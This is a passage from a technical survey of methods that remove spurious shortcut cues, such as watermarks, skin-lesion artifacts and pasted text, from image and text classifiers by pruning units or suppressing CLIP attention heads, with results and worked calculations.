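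The pruning schedule could be another reason. Linhardt and colleagues compared activations for ten pictures with and without each artifact. Pictures with frames or skin patches were easiest to tell apart from clean ones in layers near the input, but the method prunes these layers least. For the digits, the mark was clearest just before the last layer, where pruning is strong. This fits the pattern of results, but Linhardt and colleagues did not test a reversed schedule.

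### Can pruning create a new artifact cue?

Retraining on a small clean sample can teach a network a new misleading correlation. Linhardt and colleagues argue that their pruning rules cannot do this, because the rules only reduce the network's sensitivity.

That is true of EGEM's effect on individual units, but PCA-EGEM can spread a response to units that did not have it. In the earlier two-unit example, an artifact that had moved only the first unit, by $t$, moved both by about $0.47t$ after pruning. If the next layer used only the second unit, the artifact would now affect that layer when it had not before. Such effects may be small in practice. Linhardt and colleagues found that pruning changed the class scores comparatively little on clean pictures and often distinctly more on marked ones, as a well-targeted repair should.

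### Choosing the pruning strength without artifact pictures

Without artifact pictures, a user can rely only on clean accuracy to set the pruning strength. Linhardt and colleagues try 14 values of $\alpha$ and choose the strongest pruning that lowers validation accuracy by no more than a fixed percentage, which they call the *slack*. Their main results use a slack of 5%, the upper end of the range they recommend.

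This rule works well if the artifact's influence disappears before useful features do. On the digits, PCA-EGEM could remove the artifact's effect with no slack. Allowing 5% slack led to stronger pruning than necessary and lowered performance by about four points on both clean and marked pictures. On the carton tasks, reducing the slack to 1% left more of the watermark's influence.

The best slack also differed among the three carton tasks, although all three used the same watermark. Linhardt and colleagues think this is because crates, envelopes and packets lose their important features at different pruning strengths. The right setting therefore depends on the classes as well as the artifact, so a value tuned on one pair may not suit another.

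The rule also becomes coarse with small samples. Linhardt and colleagues reserve a fifth of the clean pictures for validation. With two classes of 25 pictures each, the validation set has ten pictures, so 5% is half a picture and the rule allows no additional errors. With 700 pictures per class, it allows 14.

Validation pictures that contain the artifact can be an even worse guide, since a network can score higher on them by using it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure for choosing among repaired models. A program alters validation pictures until the model changes its answer, and a teacher, who may be a person, judges whether each alteration changed the relevant feature. The *feedback accuracy* is the share of alterations that did. A model that changes its answer when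 only a copyright tag changes would score badly. The measure requires a good image generator and a competent teacher, but the teacher does not need to know the artifact in advance. One could presumably use it to set pruning strength, although Bender and colleagues developed it for retraining.

### How many clean pictures pruning needs

Linhardt and colleagues repeated the main tests with 25, 50, 200, 500 and 700 clean pictures per class. Small samples often improved artifact accuracy considerably, but clean accuracy tended to fall because the sample did not activate every useful feature. Full fine-tuning gained the most from extra pictures. On the digits, it needed more than 200 per class to reach 90% artifact accuracy, while the other methods needed only 25.

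More pictures did not always help. On the digits and the carton-versus-envelope task, both accuracies fell as the sample grew, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that sample size affects how strongly the method prunes. This could happen because the method puts a ceiling on each layer's average factor. A larger sample activates more units, so fewer have a factor of zero. To keep the same average, the method must shrink the active units more, including the useful ones.

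### Blur, colour shifts and missing parts

All the artifacts so far are things added to the image. Linhardt and colleagues also trained digit networks on images where the cue was instead blur, a colour shift or a missing lower part, and pruned the networks using 50 clean images per class. Plain EGEM lowered accuracy for all three cues, while networks pruned with PCA-EGEM remained accurate for these and for the original pixel mark.

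Linhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to how many units each cue affects. The pixel mark changed a few activations strongly, which suits a method that prunes individual units. The other cues spread their effects over more units.

A second reason may be that blur and missing parts can switch off units that are active on clean pictures, and EGEM keeps those units. If a unit outputs 5 on every clean picture and 0 on blurred ones, EGEM with $\lambda=1$ multiplies its output by $25/26$, or about 0.96, so the fall from 5 to 0 becomes a fall from 4.8 to 0. PCA-EGEM subtracts the clean average first. Because this unit never varies on clean pictures, its factor is zero, and its output stays at 5 even when the picture is blurred.

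### Faces and film reviews

Linhardt and colleagues also looked for a cue they had not chosen beforehand. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and pruned it using 200 pictures per class in which the network's evidence came mostly from the hair. Shirt collars had counted as evidence against blond hair in the original network, and they counted much less after pruning. The pruned network recognised a larger share of blond men and of blond people with neckties or goatees, while the share of all blond people it recognised barely changed.

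They checked this by covering the bottom of each picture with a photograph of a wall, which also helped the network find blond people in those groups. This supports the explanation that collars were the cue. But false alarms often rose too, so part of the gain comes from the network answering "blond" more readily. Pruning also made the network miss more blond people in blurry pictures and among people wearing hats. The original network had probably relied on weaker clues, such as make-up, when the hair was hard to see.

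The clearest before-and-after figures come from a text experiment. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews used to train a language model. The model's accuracy was 92.4% on clean test reviews but fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the sentence was added to every test review. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 90.1% on clean reviews and 88.8% with the sentence added. The method can therefore work on a transformer, although the experiment tested only one added sentence in a two-class task.

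### Removing parts of a network that learned a strong cue

Pruning can help only if the network also contains features for the real task. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes earlier work on Colored MNIST, where each digit usually has its own colour. The full network relied heavily on colour, yet researchers extracted a smaller network that recognised the digits accurately. They used a specially designed set of pictures to choose which parts to keep.

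*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) tested a more extreme case with coloured backgrounds. At a correlation of 0.999 between colour and digit, the extracted network reached only 15.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A second method, which had access to unbiased pictures, also failed to find a good subnetwork, probably because the original network had barely learned the shapes of the digits. Fine-tuning the extracted network improved it considerably, presumably because it could then learn those shapes.

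This makes it important to separate the effect of pruning from that of any later training. *NeuronTune* retrains the last layer while suppressing the units it selects, so either step could explain an improvement. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) is a cleaner test because it suppresses directions inside a network without changing any weights. It finds the directions using ordinary class labels and needs no labels for the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds, whose creators pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, and by up to 10.4 points on CelebA. The directions it found on CelebA only partly matched the gender labels, so they may include other cues.

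Bender and colleagues tested the projection method of Anders and colleagues on a planted copyright tag. They pasted the tag onto CelebA faces and made its opacity depend on whether the person was smiling, with a correlation of 0.96. They averaged accuracy over the four combinations of smile and tag. A classifier that used only the tag would get two groups right and two wrong, for an average of 50%, and the original network scored 51.3%. Projecting out the tag's direction raised this to 65.9%. Bender and colleagues' own method, which retrains on altered pictures, reached 79.6%. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the planted correlation, while the projection method received perfect group labels.

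### Where a planted cue spreads

Some of the remaining reliance may come from parts of the network that the repair does not change. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for reliance on planted cues. Earlier blocks contributed more to encoding the cue, while later blocks contributed more to losing information about the real object. Removing a cue detector would not restore that information.

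Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how a cue spreads across the picture as it passes through the layers. They run an image twice, with and without the cue, and at layer $l$ replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the clean run. They then measure how much of the cue's effect on the class score this removes:

$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l}{z(x)-z(x_{\text{clean}})}.$$

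Here $z(x)$ is the score with the cue, $z(x_{\text{clean}})$ is the score without it, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement. If the cue raises the score from 4 to 10, $W_l$ is 0.83 when an early replacement lowers it to 5, and 0.17 when a late replacement lowers it only to 9.

In their tests, information about the cue spread beyond its original location before $W_l$ fell, so correcting only that location in a late layer may come too late. Late pruning could still work, because pruning a filter changes its whole map, including places the cue has spread to. But someone who looks for artifact-responsive units only where the watermark sits could miss some in later layers.

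### How natural artifacts differ from pasted ones

Pasted artifacts vary much less than natural ones. Linhardt and colleagues copied one coloured patch from a skin-lesion picture and pasted it onto the other pictures, but real patches differ in colour, shape and position. A repair might remove the response to that one patch and leave much of the response to other patches. The result of a controlled test can also depend on which artifact is used. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared plasters, rulers and reddened skin and found that only retraining greatly reduced sensitivity to all three.

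Planted cues may also be easier or harder to learn than natural ones. In the film-review experiment, the model did not learn to rely on the planted sentence when Linhardt and colleagues left out the word "unrefined". They suspect that the model had responded to the "fine" inside that word, because it already associated "fine" with positive reviews. If they are right, how strongly a network relies on a cue depends on what it learned before. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), which overlays textures on small photographs, makes claims only about those textures and not about cues already in the photographs.

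Natural artifacts often come with other differences too. Bender and colleagues also tested tissue slides from different hospitals, whose scanners and stains leave traces throughout the picture. They chose the slides so that hospital and cancer had a correlation of 0.96, the same as the tag and the smile. Refitting the last layer with group labels gained 1.7 points on the planted tag but 16.6 on the slides. The best method on the tag was second best on the slides. The tasks differ in other ways, but these results show that a ranking of repairs based on a pasted mark need not hold for a natural artifact.

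A network can also use the absence of an artifact as evidence. Coloured patches in skin-lesion datasets appear on harmless lesions, so a network may learn that a lesion without a patch is more likely to be malignant. *What is Missing?* (2026) trained a network to ignore patches where they were present. The network did well on ordinary unbiased pictures but failed on malignant lesions with a patch pasted on, because the patch removed evidence the network had been using. Plain EGEM could have the same weakness, since a unit that is active whenever there is no patch will be active on every clean picture, and the method will keep it.

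## Pruning artifact units in ImageNet, satellite and skin-lesion models

Many classifiers start as a network that someone else trained on ImageNet. The developer replaces the last layer and trains only the new one on other images, so any watermark detectors in the earlier layers remain. The new layer can give them weight even if none of the new images has a watermark, because a unit that responds to watermarks often responds to other things as well.

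Bykov and colleagues looked for such detectors in 20 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to vision transformers. They used the marked pictures described earlier and computed the same probability $A$ as for units, but for each of the 1,000 class scores.

### Classes that respond to watermarks

Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits most affected classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a much stronger effect, and they affected classes unrelated to writing, such as "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Nearly all the networks had sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet had 285. Scores for some classes reliably fell when Chinese characters appeared, so the absence of a watermark counts as evidence for those classes.

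These figures describe how a watermark affects scores, not how often it causes errors. If a watermark raised all 1,000 scores by the same amount, $A$ would be high for every class, but no prediction would change. We therefore can't infer from GoogLeNet's 285 sensitive classes how many pictures it gets wrong because of a watermark.

### Leaving out sensitive units before transfer

To test a repair, Bykov and colleagues used DenseNet-161, which summarises each picture in 2,204 numbers. They ranked these numbers by sensitivity to Chinese watermarks. They then trained new final layers on CalTech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, leaving out between none and half of the highest-ranked numbers.

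Leaving out 0.5% of the numbers (11 of them) greatly reduced the watermark sensitivity of the most sensitive new class. Leaving out 10% made the class scores even less useful for detecting watermarks and had no significant effect on accuracy.

This is good evidence that a new classifier need not inherit all of the old one's sensitivity. It is weaker evidence about errors, because Bykov and colleagues did not report accuracy on watermarked CalTech pictures. They also did not test leaving out units at random. A last layer trained on the remaining 90% might do just as well whichever tenth is missing, so the stable accuracy doesn't show that the sensitive units were useless for recognising objects.

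### Pruning close to the input

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier for ImageNet's eight kinds of truck on top of CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. Some ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. When they pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test pictures, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the wrong answers were "garbage truck".

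They then removed the feature maps that responded most to text, working in an early layer of the encoder.

| Maps removed | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with the logo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing a single map corrected 13 of the 18 misclassifications caused by the logo. Removing 20 maps eliminated the difference in accuracy between the original pictures and those with the logo, but only because accuracy on the originals had fallen to the same level.

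Kauffmann and colleagues appear to have trained a new truck classifier for each pruned encoder. This makes the result more convincing, because the training pictures still included garbage trucks with logos, so the new classifier could have used any remaining logo signal. However, the test covers only one logo, and 18 pictures is a small number.

Another repair for ImageNet networks takes the class score and subtracts the contribution of feature directions linked to a misleading cue. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested it by measuring how well the class score separates real pictures of the class from pictures that show only the cue. On this measure, 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The repair raised a ResNet-50's average from 0.630 to 0.763 without retraining, but much of the problem remained.

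Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by 0.6%, but part of that loss may be a good sign. In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", cropping often cuts the object out of the test picture, so a network that still classifies the picture correctly must be using something other than the object.

### Satellite pictures and misleading labels

The repairs above choose units or directions by how they respond to a cue. One can also choose units by their written descriptions, but a description may have little to do with the unit's role in the network. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear example.

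The Describe-and-Dissect method finds the pictures that activate a unit most and captions them automatically. A language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions, and an image generator makes ten pictures for each. The method then picks a description mainly by how strongly the pictures generated from it activate the unit.

Bai and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 that classifies EuroSAT satellite images into ten types of land cover. In the fourth and last group of layers, the most common label was "fishing", given to 41.65% of the units. Removing all the units labeled "fishing" left accuracy in every class unchanged to two decimal places.

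The label "fishing" covered 853 of the 2,048 units at this point in a ResNet-50. If those units contributed anything to the class scores, removing them should have changed at least a few predictions, so they are probably inactive on satellite pictures. They could still be labeled "fishing" because Bai and colleagues also searched ImageNet and another general image collection for pictures that activate them. The units may respond to photographs of people fishing, which the network would never process in actual use.

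Removing the 29.74% of units labelled "pink" or "purple" had a drastic effect.

| Land cover | Accuracy before pruning | Without "pink" and "purple" units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual crop | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| River | 92.8% | 76.0% |
| Highway | 96.0% | 62.0% |
| Permanent crop | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Forest | 98.0% | 0% |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 93.7% | 0% |
| Industrial | 96.8% | 0% |
| Pasture | 91.5% | 0% |
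| Residential | 98.7% | 0% |
| Sea or lake | 97.3% | 0% |
| Average | 95.3% | 24.3% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the classes that collapsed. The experiment shows that the network depends on these units, but not that they detect an artifact. Removing units that correctly detect forests would also reduce accuracy on forests to zero. The classes that kept their accuracy are hard to interpret too, because a damaged network that labels most pictures "annual crop" will still get most annual crops right.

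This test also lacks a random-pruning comparison. Bai and colleagues made that comparison in a different satellite model, removing about half the units in one layer and keeping the final classifier fixed. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 49.5% when they chose the units at random, and to 56.0% when they chose units whose descriptions matched no other unit's. In a similar test where they retrained the classifier after pruning, accuracy reached 70.0% and 72.0%, respectively. Removing a large share of a layer can therefore greatly reduce accuracy whatever the units' labels, and retraining can hide most of that damage.

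A better test for the units linked to pink and purple would change the tint of the satellite images and measure accuracy before and after pruning. If the units carry an unwanted colour cue, pruning them should make the network's predictions more stable when the tint changes.

### Plasters, rulers and red skin

The melanoma experiment in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* includes a test of this kind on a VGG16 that separates melanoma from other skin lesions in the ISIC 2019 collection. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that plasters appear mostly beside benign lesions in such pictures.

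SemanticLens labels a unit by taking the 20 pictures that activate it most, cropping them to the relevant part, and passing them through a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. It then compares their average vector with the vectors of written descriptions. Some units matched medical signs such as a blue-white veil, while others matched "red skin", "band-aid" or "ruler". The units for red skin and band-aids counted strongly towards "other", and those for rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

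The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they pruned 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer without retraining. In the other, they retrained the network after removing pictures with artifacts and pasting handmade artifacts onto random training pictures so that artifacts no longer predicted the class.

Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures. The largest gain was for melanoma, from 71.4% to 72.8%. Most of the 2,533 test pictures are not melanoma, so this gain amounts to fewer than 18 pictures.

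The results changed greatly when the researchers added artifacts to the clean pictures. For plasters and rulers, they cut the object out of a real photograph with a soft-edged mask and pasted it onto another photograph. For red skin, they tinted the whole picture by mixing 70% of each pixel with 30% of a fixed pink, which turns a brown pixel with RGB values (150, 120, 100) into roughly (174, 122, 115).

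| Added artifact | After pruning 40 units | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red tint | Still highly sensitive; accuracy on non-melanoma pictures fell by over 20% | Much less sensitive |
| Plaster | Only slightly less sensitive than before | Much less sensitive |
| Ruler | Only slightly less sensitive than before | Much less sensitive |

Judged by clean accuracy alone, the two repairs were about equally good. The comparison somewhat favours retraining, because only the retrained network had been trained on pasted artifacts.

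### Other repairs for skin-lesion models

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found the same reliance on redness in a linear classifier on top of a CLIP encoder trained on skin lesions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few components from a large set. Two of the most influential components corresponded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanoma from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

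This is expected if redness counts as evidence against melanoma. It also makes the SemanticLens result for red skin puzzling, because the tint lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures even though the red-skin units had contributed to that class. Perhaps pruning removed those units and left others through which redness raises the melanoma score, or perhaps the published description names the wrong class.

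Dreyer and colleagues repaired their classifier by retraining it on image vectors with random amounts of redness added. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a squared-error loss, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the red direction, with length one, and let $\varepsilon$ be random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average loss for an image vector $x$ with label $y$ is

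$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x+\varepsilon u)-y)^2\big]=(w^\top x-y)^2+\sigma^2(w^\top u)^2.$$

The last term penalises any dependence on redness. With enough noise, $w^\top u$ approaches zero, as it would if the direction were removed, but training also adjusts all the other weights, so the classifier can make better use of other evidence. After this repair, added redness lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6 (each within about two points).

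Skin-lesion models can also be repaired without retraining. Yang and colleagues reduced reliance on coloured patches by rewriting a layer with only ten cleaned pictures. Only benign lesions had patches, so a network that treats every patch as a sign of a benign lesion will score very well on those pictures. Their evaluation had to allow for this, because high accuracy on pictures with patches can come from relying on the patches.

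*Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning* (2025) prunes units sensitive to skin tone, which is a property of the patient, not an artifact. Like *NeuronTune*, it combines pruning with further training.

### Why sensitivity survives pruning

The pruned melanoma network may have stayed sensitive to the cue because the labels missed some detectors, many units each encoded the cue weakly, or the signal bypassed the pruned layer.

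The network's structure rules out the last of these. VGG16 is a single chain of layers with no skip connections, so everything that affects the prediction must pass through the 512 units. Any remaining sensitivity must have come through the 472 units the researchers kept. In a ResNet, this argument would hold only if they had pruned after a block adds its skip connection.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether pruning missed some artifact detectors or the artifact cue is spread thinly across many units. If the remaining units feed the class score directly, one could find out by pasting an artifact into an image and multiplying each unit's change in activation by its weight, which gives that unit's contribution to the change in the score.

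Suppose a plaster still changes the score by 2 after pruning. If two units contribute 0.9 each, the labels missed two strong plaster detectors. Better labels would hardly help if the change instead comes from 400 units that contribute 0.005 each. A unit's label depends only on the 20 pictures that activate it most, so a unit that responds most to ragged borders will be labelled as a border detector even if a plaster also activates it slightly.

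Some indirect evidence suggests that the cue was spread across units. SemanticLens found that, for the ImageNet class "ox", no unit in a VGG16 had a relevance above 8.0%, while one in a ResNet-50 reached 60.8%. But the melanoma network was trained with a penalty that favours sparse activations, which in the same study made units more specialised and less redundant. It may therefore have concentrated its cues more than an ordinary VGG16 does.

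The DenseNet experiment is more informative about this because Bykov and colleagues ranked units by their measured response, without using labels. The new last layer received information about the image only from these units, so any sensitivity that remained after they excluded the top 11 must have come from lower-ranked units. This suggests that a few units detect watermarks strongly and a larger number detect them weakly.

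In the truck experiment, removing five maps almost closed the gap, which seems to suggest the opposite, but those maps were near the input, before the encoder's first skip connection. A few early maps that respond to strokes could provide input to many later units, so a cue can be concentrated in an early layer and spread out in a late one. Early pruning would then need fewer removals but could damage more of the features built from those maps.

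Removing a direction instead of individual units helps when a cue is spread across units, but only if the direction is right. Pahde and colleagues warn that the weights of a linear classifier, which are commonly used to find an artifact's direction, can be misleading because they also depend on other variation in the pictures. Suppose an artifact raises only the first of two units, by $t$, while lighting raises and lowers both units together. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the lighting, which gives the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Projecting that direction out changes the artifact's signal from $(t,0)$ to $(t/2,\,t/2)$, so half the signal remains in the first unit and an equal amount appears in the second.

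Even a well-chosen set of directions may capture useful evidence along with the cue. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* found that the group of directions for the carton watermark also contained legitimate contributions, especially negative ones.

Some of the remaining sensitivity to redness may be a response to the lesion's own colour, which is medical evidence. The pink tint in the SemanticLens test covers the lesion as well as the skin around it. After Dreyer and colleagues retrained their classifier, one of the red components began to count towards melanoma, which they consider valid if it reflects the colour of the lesion itself. Tinting only the surrounding skin would separate sensitivity to red skin from sensitivity to the lesion's colour. Pasted plasters and rulers have less of this problem, as long as they don't cover the lesion.

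## Suppressing the parts of CLIP that read text

CLIP's ability to read makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. In CLIP's vision transformers, much of the information about writing reaches the final image vector through a few attention heads. Several recent methods try to reduce the vulnerability by switching those heads off. These methods target all writing, whereas the "iPod" edit changed CLIP's response to a single word.

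### Attention heads and the class token

A vision transformer turns each patch of a picture into a vector, called a *token*. ViT-B/16 normally uses 196 patch tokens, arranged in a 14 by 14 grid. It also adds a *class token*, which doesn't belong to any patch and gathers information from the patches layer by layer. CLIP computes the image vector from the class token's final state.

Tokens exchange information only through *attention heads*. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. To update the class token, a head gives every token $t$ a weight $A_t$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes

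$$o=\sum_t A_t v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is a vector calculated from token $t$. The layer then multiplies $o$ by a weight matrix and adds the result to the class token. A written word can therefore affect CLIP's prediction only if some head passes information about it from the patches to the class token.

### How Dyslexify chooses heads

*Dyslexify* first looks for the layers where information about text reaches the class token. It uses ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and pastes a wrong class name onto each picture. It then trains two linear classifiers, known as *probes*, on the class token after each layer, one to name the object and the other to name the pasted word.

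In five CLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, accuracy at identifying the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy at identifying the word was low in the early layers, rose steeply in the later half and ended above 99%. Attention layers raised accuracy, while feedforward layers tended to lower it, so the researchers focused on the attention heads.

They scored each head using 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text. They added text at the bottom of each one, in the area covered by the lowest two rows of patches, and measured

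$$\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text patches}}A_t}{\sum_{t\in\text{all patches}}A_t},$$

which is the share of the class token's attention to patches that falls on the text. On a 14 by 14 grid, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 2/14, or 0.14. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the later half, and the word probe improved sharply only after the layers containing them.

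A high score does not prove that a head transmits the word. The score excludes the class token's attention to itself, so a head could score highly while passing on very little from any patch. The score also does not account for what the vectors $v_t$ contain.

The method therefore tests the heads by switching them off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one. After each step it measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 and on the copy with pasted words. If switching off a head doesn't improve accuracy on the copy, the method skips that head. The search ends after ten skips in a row, or when switching off another head would bring the total drop in clean accuracy to one percentage point.

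This search selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 24 to 29 in each of the larger models. It works without gradients but needs class labels, because it measures accuracy at every step.

### Shifting attention away from the patches

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the chosen heads cause the errors, the researchers set the class token's attention weight on itself in those heads to a value $\alpha$ and rescaled the patch weights to add up to $1-\alpha$.

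Suppose an attention head assigns weights of 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to text patches and 0.2 to the remaining patches. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.6 changes these weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The attacks became less effective as $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 1.

This is good evidence that the heads transmit the attack. It doesn't show that they transmit only text, because the rescaling reduces attention to every patch in the same proportion. In the example, text patches receive three times as much attention as other patches before and after the change.

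The heads seem to direct their attention to the class token when a picture contains no text. In ViT-B, the head with the highest text score gave more attention to patches when a picture had a pasted word. On the original ImageNet-100 pictures, its attention to patches formed two clusters, and the pictures in the higher cluster contained incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright tags. This head is thus an artifact-responsive unit in the sense used for watermarks, although the researchers found it using pasted words.

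### Accuracy on handwritten attacks

The main comparison is with a method that leaves the image encoder alone. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, train one artificial word and place it before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". All of CLIP's weights stay fixed. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on pictures with a wrong name pasted on them. The second penalises any change the prefix makes to the class probabilities for the clean picture. The prefix moves the vector for "dog" away from pictures of the written word, and the second term is meant to preserve the vector's match with pictures of dogs.

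Azuma and Matsui also created RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects tagged with the wrong class name. They wrote the tags in pen in three letter styles. The table gives the accuracy of a ViT-L on this set, on two smaller sets of objects with sticky notes (Disentangling and PAINT), and on three ordinary datasets.

| | Unmodified | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
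| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

The 8.8-point lead on RTA-100 amounts to 88 photographs. On PAINT, which has only 110 photographs, the difference is about five. On Disentangling, which has 180, Defense-Prefix gets 40 more right, far too many to be due to chance.

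This weakness seems specific to ViT-L, since the same procedure raised ViT-B's accuracy on Disentangling by 31 points, to 85.0%. Later methods that suppress heads also did worse than Defense-Prefix on Disentangling with ViT-L. Some of the information about these words in ViT-L may pass through heads that none of the methods select.

Across the five models, *Dyslexify* raised accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 17 points. Clean accuracy stayed within one point of the original, except that ViT-L lost 1.2 points on Food-101 and 1.7 on Aircraft. The search limits the accuracy loss only on ImageNet-100, so the loss on other images could be larger.

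### Comparison with blurring the text

We can measure how much of the attack's effect remains using the pasted words on ImageNet-100, but not using RTA-100, which has no matching photographs without tags. The table gives the artifact gap for the original models and two repairs, calculated from the published accuracies. The second repair runs a text detector on each picture and blurs every region it finds.

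| Artifact gap, in points | Unmodified | Dyslexify | Blurring detected text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 27.4 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| ViT-L | 27.9 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| ViT-H | 29.7 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| ViT-G | 36.5 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 23.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

Switching off heads closes between 62% and 74% of the gap, and clean accuracy barely changes, so most of the improvement is real. Blurring the text does better in every model, with an equally small effect on clean pictures. However, it requires running a text detector on every picture, while suppressing a fixed set of heads adds no computation. Someone who only wants the highest accuracy and can run a text detector has little reason to modify CLIP.

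### Words on skin-lesion photographs

The researchers also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a ViT-L-based CLIP model for skin lesions. They pasted wrong diagnoses onto the photographs, searched for heads again, and measured accuracy on the ISIC 2019 collection.

| Accuracy | Clean, before | With text, before | Clean, after | With text, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISIC 2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 77.5% | 70.9% |
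| Melanoma set | 84.1% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 40.2% | 24.4% |

On the melanoma set, the repair closed most of the gap. On HAM10k, where the model must choose among seven diagnoses, accuracy with text rose by 4.9 points, but clean accuracy rose almost as much, so the gap only fell from 16.2 points to 15.8. The suppressed heads must have been harming predictions on HAM10k even without pasted words, though the experiment doesn't show why.

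Real lesion photographs are also unlikely to have a diagnosis pasted on them. The usual artifacts in these collections are plasters, rulers and reddened skin, and suppressing heads selected for reading text may not change how the model responds to them.

### The cost to reading

A model that ignores text will do worse on any task that requires reading. The researchers measured this by asking CLIP to choose the right word from a list for pictures in IIIT5K, a collection of pictures of words. With the shorter lists, the repair lowered ViT-L's accuracy from 65.8% to 35.5%, and ViT-B's also fell by about 30 points. ViT-H's fell less, from 63.5% to 51.3%.

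The repair makes CLIP considerably worse at reading text, but doesn't remove the ability entirely. The researchers recommend the modified models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Average accuracy on ImageNet-100 is a poor measure of this loss, because text helps to identify few of its pictures. A shop's product search could lose much more accuracy if packages look alike apart from their labels.

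### Finding the heads in under a minute

The search is slow because it tests heads one by one. On the full ImageNet-100 training set, it took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L, although the researchers found that a much smaller sample gives nearly the same heads. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the search with a score that also accounts for each patch's contribution.

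They pick a random direction $u$ in the space of a head's output. The strength of that direction in the output is $F=\sum_j A_j\,(v_j^\top u)$. They then calculate how $F$ would change if the head gave slightly more attention to patch $j$. If $s_j$ is the raw attention score that the head converts into the weight $A_j$, the answer is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(v_j^\top u-F).$$

Suppose three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first contains the direction, with $v_1^\top u=2$. Then $F=1$, and the derivatives are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The first patch gets a positive value because the head attends to it and it carries more of the direction than average. A patch that receives a lot of attention but carries only the average amount gets zero, whereas a score based on attention alone would be high.

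For each direction, Liu and colleagues average the positive values over the text patches, giving $M_{\text{text}}$, and over all other patches, giving $M_{\text{rest}}$. The head's text score is the average of

$$\frac{M_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{text}}+M_{\text{rest}}}$$

over many random directions and pictures. They examine only the last fifth of the layers and by default select heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In those heads, they set $\alpha$ to 1, so the class token attends only to itself.

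They justify using random directions by arguing that, with enough of them, at least one should line up well with the direction for text. They derive how many are needed, and argue that the number is manageable because a head's output space is small. But the score averages over all the directions instead of picking the best one, so this argument doesn't quite explain why the method works.

A simpler explanation comes from the average itself. For a random direction with normally distributed entries, the average positive part of the derivative is proportional to

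$$A_j\,\|v_j-o\|,$$

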